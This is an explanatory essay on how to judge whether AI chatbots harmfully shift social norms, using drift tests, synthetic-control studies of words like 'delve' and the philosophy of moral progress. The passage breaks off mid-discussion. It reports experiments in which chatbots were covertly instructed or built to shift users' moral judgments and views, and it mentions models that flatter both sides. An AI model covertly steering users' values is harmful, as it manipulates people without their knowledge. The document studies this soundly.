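# Telling harmful AI-driven norm shift apart from moral progress and neutral drift

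## What counts as a shift in a shared norm, and how AI can cause one

Social norms are the informal rules that govern how members of a group behave and speak. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may now be helping to change them, because very large numbers of people ask these models for advice and use them to draft text. When a norm changes after the models come into use, the models may have caused the change, something else may have caused it, or the norm may have changed by chance. Whatever the cause, the change can be for the better or for the worse, and often it makes no moral difference. Telling these possibilities apart requires statistics, causal inference and moral philosophy, and the same word can have different meanings in these fields.

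### Norms and norm shifts

A norm is a rule of conduct or usage that members of a group largely follow and expect one another to follow, such as asking before lighting a cigarette in someone else's house. Brushing one's teeth in the morning isn't a norm, even though almost everybody does it, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out, the habit does not depend on expecting others to do the same.

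The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates what people believe others do (empirical expectations) from what people believe others expect of them (normative expectations). On her account, people follow a norm because they prefer to conform if they believe that enough of the group conforms and that enough of the group expects them to. Brennan and colleagues put more weight on personal attitudes. They count a principle as a norm when a significant proportion of the group hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know that the others do. Both accounts require beliefs about other people, so a norm doesn't exist just because many people privately hold the same opinion.

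A norm shift is a lasting change in a norm across a group. Smoking in public without asking permission used to be unremarkable but is now unacceptable in many places, and gendered language has similarly become less acceptable.

Many rules of language use are conventions, which each speaker has a selfish reason to follow: to be understood. Following norms of honesty or fairness usually means giving something up, so these norms depend more on people believing that others expect compliance. A new vocabulary can therefore spread through a population without any change in its moral norms.

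### Better, worse and two kinds of neutral

Moral progress is change for the morally better. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, give workplace sexism as an example: people once treated it as a morally neutral fact of life and now condemn it. Moral regress is change for the morally worse, as when padding an expense claim goes from a disgrace to something colleagues expect of each other. The Stanford encyclopedia describes how this can happen with an imagined community of honest people that a large group of thieves joins. Once members stop expecting honesty from others, they lose their reason to be honest themselves. (Which standards decide what is "better" is a separate and harder matter.)

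In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell reserve the "robust" sense of the term for improvements that involve people's moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and moral motivation. They use the example of the Roman emperor Caracalla, who extended citizenship to the free adult men of the empire in 212 CE. If he did it to raise taxes and fill the army, as some historians surmise, the edict was an improvement but not moral progress in that sense. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) similarly argue that an architect who happens to improve a design by changing it at random has not made progress. The broader usage, which counts any moral improvement as progress, is more convenient for judging AI's influence because it lets one ask whether things got better before asking how.

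Chance drift is change caused by random copying, with no variant favoured. If every new dog owner copies the breed of a randomly chosen existing owner, some breeds will become very popular and others will vanish, purely by luck. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that a model of this kind accounts for the distribution of breed popularity in the United States over 50 years, apart from some large swings in particular breeds. The same statistics apply to words and customs, although choosing a dog is a matter of taste and not a norm.

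A change is morally neutral if it leaves things neither morally better nor worse, whatever its cause. For example, a new spelling might replace an old one and work just as well.

"Neutral" has a statistical sense, about how a change happened, and a moral sense, about what the change is worth. A change can be neutral in either sense without being neutral in the other. For example, when a language academy imposes a new spelling, the resulting change is not random. Queen Mary University of London's *Study identifies how social norms change* compares norm change under regulation to the behaviour of a material under an external force. But if the old and new spellings are equivalent, nobody has gained or lost anything that matters morally.

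Dog breeds are close to the opposite case. *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution* (Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues, 2013) compared breed popularity between 1926 and 2005 with health, longevity and behaviour. It found mostly no correlation, except that popular breeds had more inherited disorders. Buyers were apparently not choosing dogs for any good quality. This isn't a clean example of chance, since following a fashion differs from copying at random, but it shows that a change with no good reason behind it can still be bad.

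A change may therefore be harmful or harmless whether or not a test rules out chance as its cause. An AI model may use a phrase unusually often because of an accident of its training. If millions of people then pick up the phrase from the model, its spread is not chance drift, because the model consistently produced that phrase more than the alternatives, even if the reason was arbitrary.

### How technology changes morals

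"Morals" here means what people believe and do about right and wrong, and leaves aside whether moral truth itself can change. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, set out and then amend a classification by two other philosophers, Danaher and Sætra, which has six mechanisms in three groups:

- **Decisions.** Technology adds or removes options, and it changes what a choice costs. Cheap contraception lowered the risks of sex outside marriage, and the taboo against it weakened.
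- **Relationships.** Technology creates new relationships, changes the burdens and expectations within existing ones, and moves power from one party to another. Smartphones made people reachable all day, and many now expect a quick reply.
- **Perception.** Technology supplies new information, mental models and metaphors. Ultrasound images changed how expectant parents think of a foetus.

The amendment concerns moral concepts, which Hopster and his co-authors call "second-order mediators". Technology changes decisions, relationships or perceptions, they argue, and concepts then turn those changes into rights and duties. By the 1960s, for example, mechanical ventilation and artificial feeding could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after the brain had irreversibly stopped working. Danaher and Sætra treat this as a case of new options, since doctors could now maintain such a body and so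 preserve its organs for donation. Hopster and his co-authors reply that the option alone did not settle what anyone was allowed to do. The concept of "brain death" gained ground after a Harvard Medical School committee reported on these patients in 1968. Under that concept, it became permissible to disconnect the patient and to take organs. A new norm also developed, the "dead donor rule", which says that removing organs must not cause the donor's death. Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026), in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, see similar pressure on the concept of responsibility from autonomous weapons and on the concept of health from gene editing.

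The reply distinguishes three versions of the claim: a weak one (concepts often mediate moral change), a moderate one (they always do) and a strong one (moral change always requires a change in the concepts themselves). It finds the moderate version plausible but needs only the weak one. The weak version also best fits the definition of a norm above. Under that definition, a norm exists if colleagues expect an answer within the hour and resent those who don't give one, even if nobody has formulated a "duty to respond". Concepts can also impede moral change. For example, people who apply "moral agent" only to humans will tend to resist new norms about how to treat robots.

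In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) examine radical moral changes such as the end of duelling in nineteenth-century Britain, and argue that technology is never the sole cause. It may only enable a change, trigger it, or help it past a tipping point. AI's share of the credit or blame would depend on which of these roles it played.

### Which mechanisms fit language models

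AI can shift norms most directly through word choice, which is also the easiest route to measure. The best-known candidate is "delve", which researchers have tracked in podcasts. Most such words carry no moral weight, but the argument about concepts suggests that words for moral concepts do. Sauer and colleagues note that the concept of sexual harassment let people understand and communicate an injustice they had struggled to describe. A model that habitually calls a quarrel "abuse", or calls abuse a "communication problem", gives its users a concept and the norms attached to it.

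Advice affects which options people consider and how they perceive them. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites Vecchione and Singh for the claim that the courses of action a person can imagine taking depend partly on the advice system's stance, such as whether it validates or directs, and whether it balances perspectives or assigns responsibility. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) raises the related possibility that models that consistently justify actions by rules, or consistently by outcomes, could change how common each way of moral thinking is in the population.

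Default framing works mainly because accepting a suggested sentence takes less effort than writing one, and the user who accepts the sentence also accepts its framing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy issues. The experimenters had deliberately made the model opinionated, so the result shows that such influence is possible but doesn't measure how much ordinary assistants shift people's views.

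Language models differ from earlier sources of advice in that the same system answers so many people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. At that scale, a slant that would be trivial in one adviser could add up if it points the same way for everyone. There is reason to doubt that it does. *Recognition Without Authorization* reports that Sachdeva and van Nuenen found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas, and that Cheng and colleagues found that models tend to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. A system that agrees with whoever is asking will entrench many existing views without moving the group in any particular direction.

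### From changed opinions to a changed norm

Teng and colleagues have some of the most direct evidence that chatbots can change moral judgments. Fifty-three people rated how immoral certain acts were on a 9-point scale. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed for the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot.

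These effects are sizeable, but they don't amount to a norm shift, and the small sample is only one reason. The chatbot tried to lower the ratings of participants who started above the midpoint of the scale and raise the ratings of those who started below it. Applied to a whole population, this would bring opinions closer together but might not change the average. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish wrongdoers was weak and inconsistent, and willingness to sanction others often helps hold a norm in place. It is also unclear how long such effects generally last. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), in which participants reasoned through dilemmas with a model and wrote advice, found only a temporary shift in their value priorities.

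The larger gap is that the experiment measured what each person thought, but a norm also depends on what people think others expect. The Stanford encyclopedia describes a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords were. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A norm can outlast the opinions that supported it when everyone privately rejects it but assumes that others still accept it.

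Chatbots may be especially likely to produce this situation. People who hear a broadcast know that others heard it too, but chatbot conversations are private, so a million users could each come to a more lenient view of some act without any of them learning that the others had. The norm would shift only once the change became visible in what people said, tolerated or stopped criticising. A chatbot could also change a norm without changing anyone's own view of rudeness, because telling users "most people would find that rude" directly affects their normative expectations.

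Tomašev and colleagues model the step from individuals to groups mathematically. Each simulated person has a set of values $V$ and a personal assistant with its own estimate $M$ of those values. At each step the person's values change by

$$\Delta V = \text{noise} + w_{soc}(\bar{V} - V) + \alpha(M - V) + w_{learn}(E - V)$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the average among the person's neighbours, $E$ is the set of values that would serve people best in current conditions, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence. The assistant updates its estimate by a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between $M$ and $V$, so it always lags behind its user.

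That lag makes people slower to adapt to changing conditions. Suppose conditions move at a steady speed $v$ and everyone moves together, so that the social term drops out. The assistant then trails its user by $v/\lambda$, and the user trails conditions by $(v/w_{learn})(1 + \alpha/\lambda)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, people lag three times as far behind as they would without assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in. AI can therefore affect a norm by keeping it from shifting, and anyone who looks only for changes will miss that effect.

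People in the model respond to what their neighbours value, not to what they think their neighbours expect, so the model cannot produce the landlords' situation. The basic model also leaves out any slant common to all assistants, because each assistant follows its own user. Giving everyone the same $M$ would represent that slant and would pull the population towards a single point. The equation is still useful because it shows that random change, social influence, AI influence and adaptation to new conditions all contribute to the same observed movement.

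### The questions a judge must answer

Someone who suspects that AI has harmfully changed a norm needs to answer six questions in order, because the earlier answers determine what the later questions are about.

1. **Is the change more than chance?** If random copying would produce a movement this large, there is no AI effect to explain, although the change may still be good or bad.
2. **Did AI cause it, and how much of it?** This takes a causal baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI influence.
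3. **Compared with what?** Calling a change better or worse takes an evaluative baseline, which need not be the causal one. If honesty was already declining and AI slowed the decline, the norm is worse than it was and better than it would have been.
4. **Is the new norm better?** Only here do moral standards enter, and a change with a large and well-established cause can turn out to make no moral difference.
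5. **How did people come to accept it?** Good reasons can bring people to a new norm, and so can pressure they never notice. Teng's participants rated the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.
6. **Who, if anyone, is harmed?** A norm can get worse without leaving any identifiable person worse off, and a norm that gets better can still cost some people a great deal.

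## Testing whether a change is more than chance

Before crediting or blaming AI for a norm shift, one needs to know how much movement chance drift alone could have produced.

### Random copying

The standard way to estimate this is the Wright–Fisher model, which geneticists use to describe how gene frequencies wander without natural selection. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman carried it over to culture. Suppose that each of $N$ people uses either "sneaked" or "snuck", and that in each new generation everyone copies a randomly chosen member of the generation before. If a share $v$ now says "snuck", the expected share in the next generation is also $v$, but the actual share will vary around it with a standard deviation of

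$$\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{N}}$$

Starting from 20%, a typical swing is 4 percentage points in a population of 100 and 0.4 points in a population of 10,000. Later swings don't reliably undo earlier ones, because each generation copies from wherever the last one ended up. Given enough time, one of the two forms disappears. (The model is neutral only in the statistical sense, so the winner could be morally better or worse.)

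Any systematic bias in copying counts as selection, whatever its cause. Speakers may favour a form because it is shorter, because it rhymes with other words or because prestigious people use it. A tendency to accept a chatbot's wording would also be selection.

In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (2017), Newberry, Ahern and colleagues used this model to test three well-known changes in English grammar. Linguists had usually attributed such changes to some pressure on speakers. They often took an S-shaped curve, in which a new form spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as evidence of that pressure. But random copying can produce the same curve when researchers group the data into a few long periods, so the curve is weak evidence of pressure.

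The first change concerned 36 verbs with both a regular and an irregular past tense. Newberry and colleagues counted about 704,000 uses in American texts from 1810 to 2009 and calculated a p-value for each verb, the probability of a result at least as extreme if only chance were at work. Six verbs had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Four of these were becoming irregular ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two were becoming regular ("weaved" and "smelled"). "Dove" gained on "dived" as cars made "drove" more common, so its rhyme with "drove" may have favored it. For most of the other verbs, chance alone could explain the change.

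With 36 tests at a threshold of 0.05, about two verbs would pass by chance even if there were no selection. This is why Newberry and colleagues put the false discovery rate among the six verbs that passed at 30%. Screening 10,000 words for AI vocabulary in the same way would produce around 500 false positives if none of the words were under selection.

The second change was the rise of "do", as when "You say not" became "You do not say". Newberry and colleagues rejected chance for negative statements (p = 0.005) and negative commands (p = 0.003), but not for affirmative questions (p = 0.18) or negative questions (p = 0.27). They suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then extended it to other sentences for consistency or ease. If they are right, chance and selection can act at different stages of the same change, and the result of a test depends on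 which stage it covers. In the third change, "Ic ne secge" became "I ne seye not" and then "I say not". Newberry and colleagues rejected chance at both steps (p = 0.02 and p = 0.04).

They also found that chance has more influence on rare words than on common ones. Many moral terms are fairly rare, so a given percentage change in one is weaker evidence of a cause than the same change in a common word.

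### The Frequency Increment Test

These p-values come from the Frequency Increment Test, which Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin developed for genetic data. It has three steps:

1. Record the share $v$ of a variant at successive times $t$, and calculate each change.
2. Rescale each change $\Delta v$ by dividing it by an amount that depends on $v$, the share at the start of the interval, and on $\Delta t$, the interval's length:

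$$Y = \frac{\Delta v}{\sqrt{2v(1-v)\,\Delta t}}$$

3. Run a t-test of whether the average $Y$ differs from zero.

The second step rescales the changes to make them comparable, because chance moves a share further over a long interval than over a short one, and further when the share is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. Under random copying, large increases are as likely as large decreases, so the average rescaled change should be close to zero.

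Here are two invented words that both rise from 20% to 34% of uses in four years:

| Year | Steady word | Change (points) | $Y$ | Erratic word | Change (points) | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | | 20% | | |
| 1 | 23% | +3 | 0.053 | 30% | +10 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 27% | +4 | 0.067 | 22% | −8 | −0.123 |
| 3 | 30% | +3 | 0.048 | 36% | +14 | 0.239 |
| 4 | 34% | +4 | 0.062 | 34% | −2 | −0.029 |

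The t-statistic is the average $Y$ divided by its standard error, which for four values is half their standard deviation. For the steady word, the average is 0.0574 and the standard deviation is 0.0087, so $t = 0.0574/0.00435 \approx 13.2$. For the erratic word, they are 0.066 and 0.170, so $t = 0.066/0.085 \approx 0.77$. With four values, $t$ has to exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the steady word's change is significant. The p-values are about 0.001 for the steady word and 0.5 for the erratic word.

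The erratic word has a slightly larger average change, but its changes vary more from year to year. If chance can move a word up 10 points one year and down 8 the next, it can easily leave that word 14 points higher after four years. The steady word's changes are so similar that chance must have little effect on it, and random effects that small would be very unlikely to move it up four years in a row at nearly the same rate.

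The test estimates the strength of chance from the series itself, so it doesn't require knowing $N$. This is useful for language, where $N$ depends on the number of speakers, how often they meet a word, and how long they remember it.

A high p-value doesn't show that a change was random. Newberry and colleagues, for example, think selection probably favored "knit" over "knitted" but was too weak relative to chance to detect (p = 0.76). If a word spreads steadily enough to give a low p-value, the test still doesn't identify the cause, which could be a chatbot, a television series or a new school textbook.

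### How the data can mislead the test

Researchers usually have to pool their counts into longer periods, or "bins", because a word may hardly occur in any one year. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, reran the verb analysis with 13 ways of binning. The broad finding held, since most binnings gave significant results for between three and seven of the 36 verbs, but the particular verbs varied. "Sneak", for example, was significant with almost every binning that equalised the number of examples per period, and with none that used periods of equal length. Only 63% of all the results met the test's assumption that the rescaled changes follow a normal distribution.

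Newberry and colleagues had cited the change from "burnt" to "burned" as one that chance could explain. But "burned" was already at 86% in the first of their bins, so most of the change didn't show. When Karjus and colleagues used ten-year bins, its share rose from 36% to 62% to 82%, which looks much more like strong selection.

Karjus and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the test detected moderate selection well but missed strong selection more than 90% of the time when the data had only ten bins. The new form took over so quickly that most periods showed no change. This is a serious limitation for studying AI, since a phrase could plausibly spread within a year or two of a model's release. Monthly data would help if each month contains enough examples. Karjus and colleagues suggest at least 100 per period, and recommend trying several binnings and reporting whether the result changes.

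The test also requires variants that compete to express the same meaning. "Sneaked" and "snuck" qualify, but "delve" has no single alternative. Counting its occurrences per million words is not an adequate substitute, because words also rise and fall with the subjects people write about. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (Karjus, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) found that changes in a word's frequency correlate with changes in the popularity of its topics, and recommends adjusting for this. If a moral word such as "consent" becomes more common, people may have adopted a new norm, or newspapers may have covered more trials.

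Opposing biases can also hide each other. Madsen (2012) points out in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* that when some people favour common variants and others favour rare ones, the population as a whole can look as if everyone copied at random. If one chatbot made its users more formal and another made its users less formal, the overall figures might show no change.

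Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, developed a method that avoids some of these problems and also estimates the strength of selection. In their version of the Wright–Fisher model, selection of strength $s$ multiplies the odds of a variant by $e^s in each generation, so $s = 0$ means pure chance. They find the values of $s$ and $N$ that make the observed series most probable, then fit the model again with $s$ fixed at zero. The first fit is always at least as good as the second, so they test whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. They do this by simulating 1,000 series of pure chance and counting how many show a larger improvement.

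This method doesn't assume that changes are normally distributed. The older test does, and when Guerrero Montero and colleagues applied it to the 36 verbs with three bin widths, that assumption failed in 30 of 108 results. The new method classified "burn" and "spill", two of the original examples of chance, as cases of selection. The p-values for some verbs still varied with bin width, which the researchers attribute to the data, since some changes are hard to classify.

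They also used the method to estimate when selection changed, using Spanish spellings that the Real Academia Española reformed between 1763 and 1881. For all five groups of words, the estimated date was within 12 years of the reform. When the academy replaced "ss" with "s", the estimate of $s$ for the old spelling went from −0.008 to −0.37, so its odds began to fall by about 31% per generation of the model. But in two of the groups, where "j" replaced "x" and "i" replaced "y", writers were abandoning the old spelling before the academy acted.

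An analyst could use the same method, with the same caution, to look for a break around the release of ChatGPT. A break near that date could reflect either an effect of AI or a trend that had already begun. To tell which, the analyst would need a comparison with people whom AI did not affect, for instance through a synthetic control.

### When many people copy one AI model

In the basic model, anyone can copy anyone. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) show in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* that if only $R$ out of $N$ people pass on their variant, chance acts as strongly as it would in a population of $R$ people. They call $R$ the effective population size. If 1,000 people all learn from the same ten, a variant that starts with a 20% share typically swings by 13 percentage points instead of 1.3. If they all learn from one person, the effective size is 1, and that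 person's variant takes over in a single generation.

A smaller effective size usually means less variety as well. Deffner and colleagues compare two populations in which one person in ten invents something new each generation. The second has twice as many people as the first, but its effective size is about 92, compared with 500 for the first. At any time, the first should have about 223 variants and the second about 41.

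Deffner and colleagues modelled people learning from other people, so extending their result to AI is an inference. If many people copy one language model, they draw on fewer independent sources, and chance swings should grow. A population of millions could then behave like a very small one for a particular phrase or norm.

The analogy needs adjusting because a language model doesn't have a single habit the way a teacher might. It may use one phrase in 30% of the relevant answers and an alternative in the other 70%, and a million users who each copy a different answer will reproduce that mix quite accurately. While that version of the model is in use, it steadily pulls its users towards that mix, which the Frequency Increment Test would tend to classify as selection. Chance enters through training, which happened to produce 30% and not 60%. The larger random swings should therefore appear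 between versions of a model, with little extra randomness from one conversation to the next.

The test assumes that the effective population size stays constant, which would be false if people stopped copying each other and began copying a chatbot. A huge sample of text from users of one model can also give a tiny p-value even if the direction of change was an accident of training. Comparing several models would help test for this. If most of them favour the same phrase, a fluke in one training run becomes an unlikely explanation, though the models aren't fully independent because developers train them on overlapping data.

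### Why chance drift can still do damage

Random change does not tend to preserve what is useful. Madsen notes that people in small populations can lose even valuable skills and technologies if those who have them happen to have no imitators. A norm could disappear in the same way. For example, a profession might have a custom of telling clients about mistakes. If the few senior members who still follow it retire without having trained anyone, the custom is lost and clients are worse off, even though nobody decided against it.

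The economist Robin Hanson thinks something like this is happening to modern civilisation. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to natural selection among cultures, which needs enough variety and selection pressure to keep up with environmental change and random change within each culture. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease eliminated many that adopted harmful norms. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and, at the elite level, into something close to a single world culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of peace and wealth. The environment also changes faster, and people celebrate activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival.

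Hanson accepts that selection still works well for technology and business practices, which individuals and firms can vary on their own. He worries about norms that a person can't easily change alone, such as those around marriage and children. His main evidence is falling fertility. He projects that population and innovation will decline, and that small groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually dominate.

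Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than the tests above, which use it for chance change. He includes random movement, but also campaigns by activists and a predictable return to older human inclinations as pressure relaxes. The Frequency Increment Test would count a successful campaign as selection, so it can neither confirm nor refute most of what he claims. He comes closest to describing random copying in *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, where he argues that people now inherit more abstract values, which are harder to copy accurately. The errors might cancel out if everyone learned from many independent examples, but people often learn from the same films, songs and historical events. By that reasoning, a chatbot that millions of people consult would be another shared source.

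The main reply to Hanson is that a culture's survival isn't the same as its goodness. The blog post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a less fertile liberal culture, then selection among cultures is working, and the reasons for regretting the outcome (less innovation, less liberty) come from the culture that lost. Hanson largely accepts this in the comments. He answers that people who value things about their culture should want it to survive, and that the fall of a culture this global would probably be destructive for nearly everyone. A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* makes the related point that most people in 1500 would have regarded votes for women as a disastrous maladaptation.

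I think this reply shows that we can't infer "morally worse" from "maladaptive", but it doesn't answer the narrower warning that a society will probably accumulate harmful norms if it has lost its means of discarding them. How alarming that is depends on whether people have other means, such as argument, science and deliberate reform. In *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell criticise as badly oversimplified a similar argument, which appeals to cultural evolution to show that it is reckless to stop treating some conduct as a moral matter.

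*Considerations on Cultural Drift* is broadly sympathetic to Hanson but calls his predicted fall in innovation the weakest part of his case. It quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks specialised institutions have made scientific progress much less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics, though he grants that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going.

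*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that culture has stayed roughly tied to human needs because it has so far depended on people to create it, choose among its products and pass them on. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to lose followers. If AI systems take over more of this work, culture could keep developing while serving people less and less well, even if no AI system intended this. In the equation from Tomašev and colleagues, this would correspond to a fall in $w_{learn}$, the rate at which people's values adjust to what would serve them best.

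In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) considers culture the most insidious route to disempowerment because it changes the preferences and values people would use to recognise the problem and resist it. Unlike someone who loses a job to AI, a person whose idea of friendship has slowly changed may not notice and may be content.

AI-made culture still has to win over people. They can ignore a story they find empty, reject advice that makes them miserable, and use AI to notice that a norm is serving them badly. This reassurance is fairly convincing where the harm is quick and easy to see. It is weaker where the harm is slow, because people's choices then reward whatever holds their attention, and weaker still if AI systems increasingly decide what people see. But human authorship never guaranteed that culture would be closely tied to human needs either. People invented duelling and kept it up for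 centuries. If Hanson is right, the tie had already loosened before chatbots existed, so AI may be worsening a problem it didn't start.

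## Estimating how much of a change AI caused

Once chance is an unlikely explanation for a change, the next step is to estimate the causal baseline, which is what would have happened without AI. AI's effect is the difference between that baseline and what actually happened. Suppose the share of people who think it wrong to read a partner's messages falls from 60% to 55%. If it would have fallen to 58% without AI, AI lowered it by 3 points. If it would have risen to 62%, AI lowered it by 7 points, which is more than the observed fall of 5 points.

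Nobody can observe the baseline directly. Groups of people whom AI has not reached could serve as a substitute, but few remain, so the most careful study so far compares words instead of people.

### Building a baseline for "delve"

Synthetic control is a method for cases where no single comparison is good enough. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used it to estimate the effect of California's tobacco control programme. No other state's smoking trend before the programme quite matched California's, so they built a weighted mix of states whose combined trend did, and used it to estimate how much Californians would have smoked without the programme.

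Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, applied the same idea to words, and by July 2026 had extended the work to podcasts published up to April 2026. They chose speech because a word in an essay may come from pasted AI text, whereas people talking without a script have to produce the word themselves. From about 1.4 million English-language episodes, they kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking, then removed any that sounded scripted. To detect scripted speech, they used an audio classifier trained on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections, which was about 90% accurate. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

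They also needed to know which words ChatGPT prefers. They asked several of OpenAI's models to polish or rephrase scientific abstracts and compared the share of texts containing each word before editing ($p_{human}$) and after it ($p_{GPT}$):

$$\text{GPT score} = \ln\frac{p_{GPT}}{1-p_{GPT}} - \ln\frac{p_{human}}{1-p_{human}}$$

A positive score means the models tend to add the word. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so editing multiplied the odds of finding it in an abstract by more than 50.

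To build the baseline for "delve", Yakura and colleagues looked for "donor" words, which play the part of the other states. They excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, because a word like "explore" might become rarer if people switched to "delve". They also excluded words that the models clearly favour or avoid. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose use had moved most like that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. If $y_{j,t}$ is the logarithm of the share of episodes containing donor $j$ in month $t$, the synthetic control is

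$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j w_j\,y_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

with the weights $w_j$ chosen to match "delve" as closely as possible before the release. Five words received most of the weight: "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). The list looks odd, but donors only have to share a history of use with "delve", and a similar meaning would be a drawback.

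The estimated effect is the gap between "delve" and this mix after November 2022. This estimate assumes that speakers did not anticipate ChatGPT's release, that the close match would have continued without it, and that ChatGPT did not affect the donors. Yakura and colleagues regard the last assumption as the hardest to guarantee. If chatbots made all speech more formal, "convey" might have risen too, and the gap would understate the effect on "delve". Strictly, the method estimates how much more "delve" changed than words that ChatGPT uses neither much more nor much less often than people do.

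### What happened to the words

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its baseline, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
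| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Sample across categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The 44% figure means that 44% more science and technology episodes contained the word than the baseline predicts, not that ChatGPT caused 44% of the change.

Yakura and colleagues ran two kinds of placebo test to see whether the method produces such gaps even without an effect from ChatGPT. First, they treated each of the 100 donors as if it were the word ChatGPT favoured, and measured how much worse the synthetic control fitted after the release than before. The fit worsened more for "delve" than for any donor (p = 1/101, or about 0.01). Second, they repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all earlier than the real one. For the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, growth relative to the controls hardly changed at the false dates but sped up at the real one (p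 = 0.034, the lowest value possible with 28 false dates).

Testing false dates can't rule out some other event in late 2022 as the cause. The pattern across words is the best reply to that worry. Of the 36 words, 28 rose relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly, and the average rise was larger for words that ChatGPT favoured more strongly. A rival explanation would have to account for "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" all rising at once. The causal claim is persuasive because Yakura and colleagues chose the 36 words in advance, by their GPT scores. When they instead ranked words only by how clearly their use had changed, the steepest falls included "pandemic" and "vaccine", and the rises included "gpu" and "python". Those changes were real but had little to do with ChatGPT's style.

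The typical effect was much smaller than the one on "delve". Across the 36 words, growth relative to the controls sped up by an average of about 7% a year. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become noticeably rarer.

The effect on "delve" also didn't last. The gap peaked around mid-2024, and by the winter of 2025–26 the estimate for science and technology was below the baseline, although the interval for the difference includes zero. People had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and the models had changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" in computer-edited abstracts by about 380 and GPT-4o by about 40, while GPT-5 uses it less than people do. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have so far stayed above their baselines, but an analyst who stopped collecting data in early 2024 would have put all four words in the same category.

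An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that conversation with a chatbot can itself change how people speak. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When they then described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

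Random assignment rules out the possibility that the chatbot merely picked up words that were already spreading. But the experiment lasted one session, and people care little whether a mug is called a "cup". They may resist more when the choice is between calling someone "selfish" and saying the person "set a boundary".

### AI-written text and changed human habits

Written text is easier to collect than speech but harder to interpret, because AI may have written some of it. The average text could change even if people's own writing habits stayed the same.

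Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied convergence, meaning a fall in variety, using more than 880,000 texts across three studies. Their paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. To follow writing over time, they scored the complexity of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and tracked the monthly variance of those scores from 2018.

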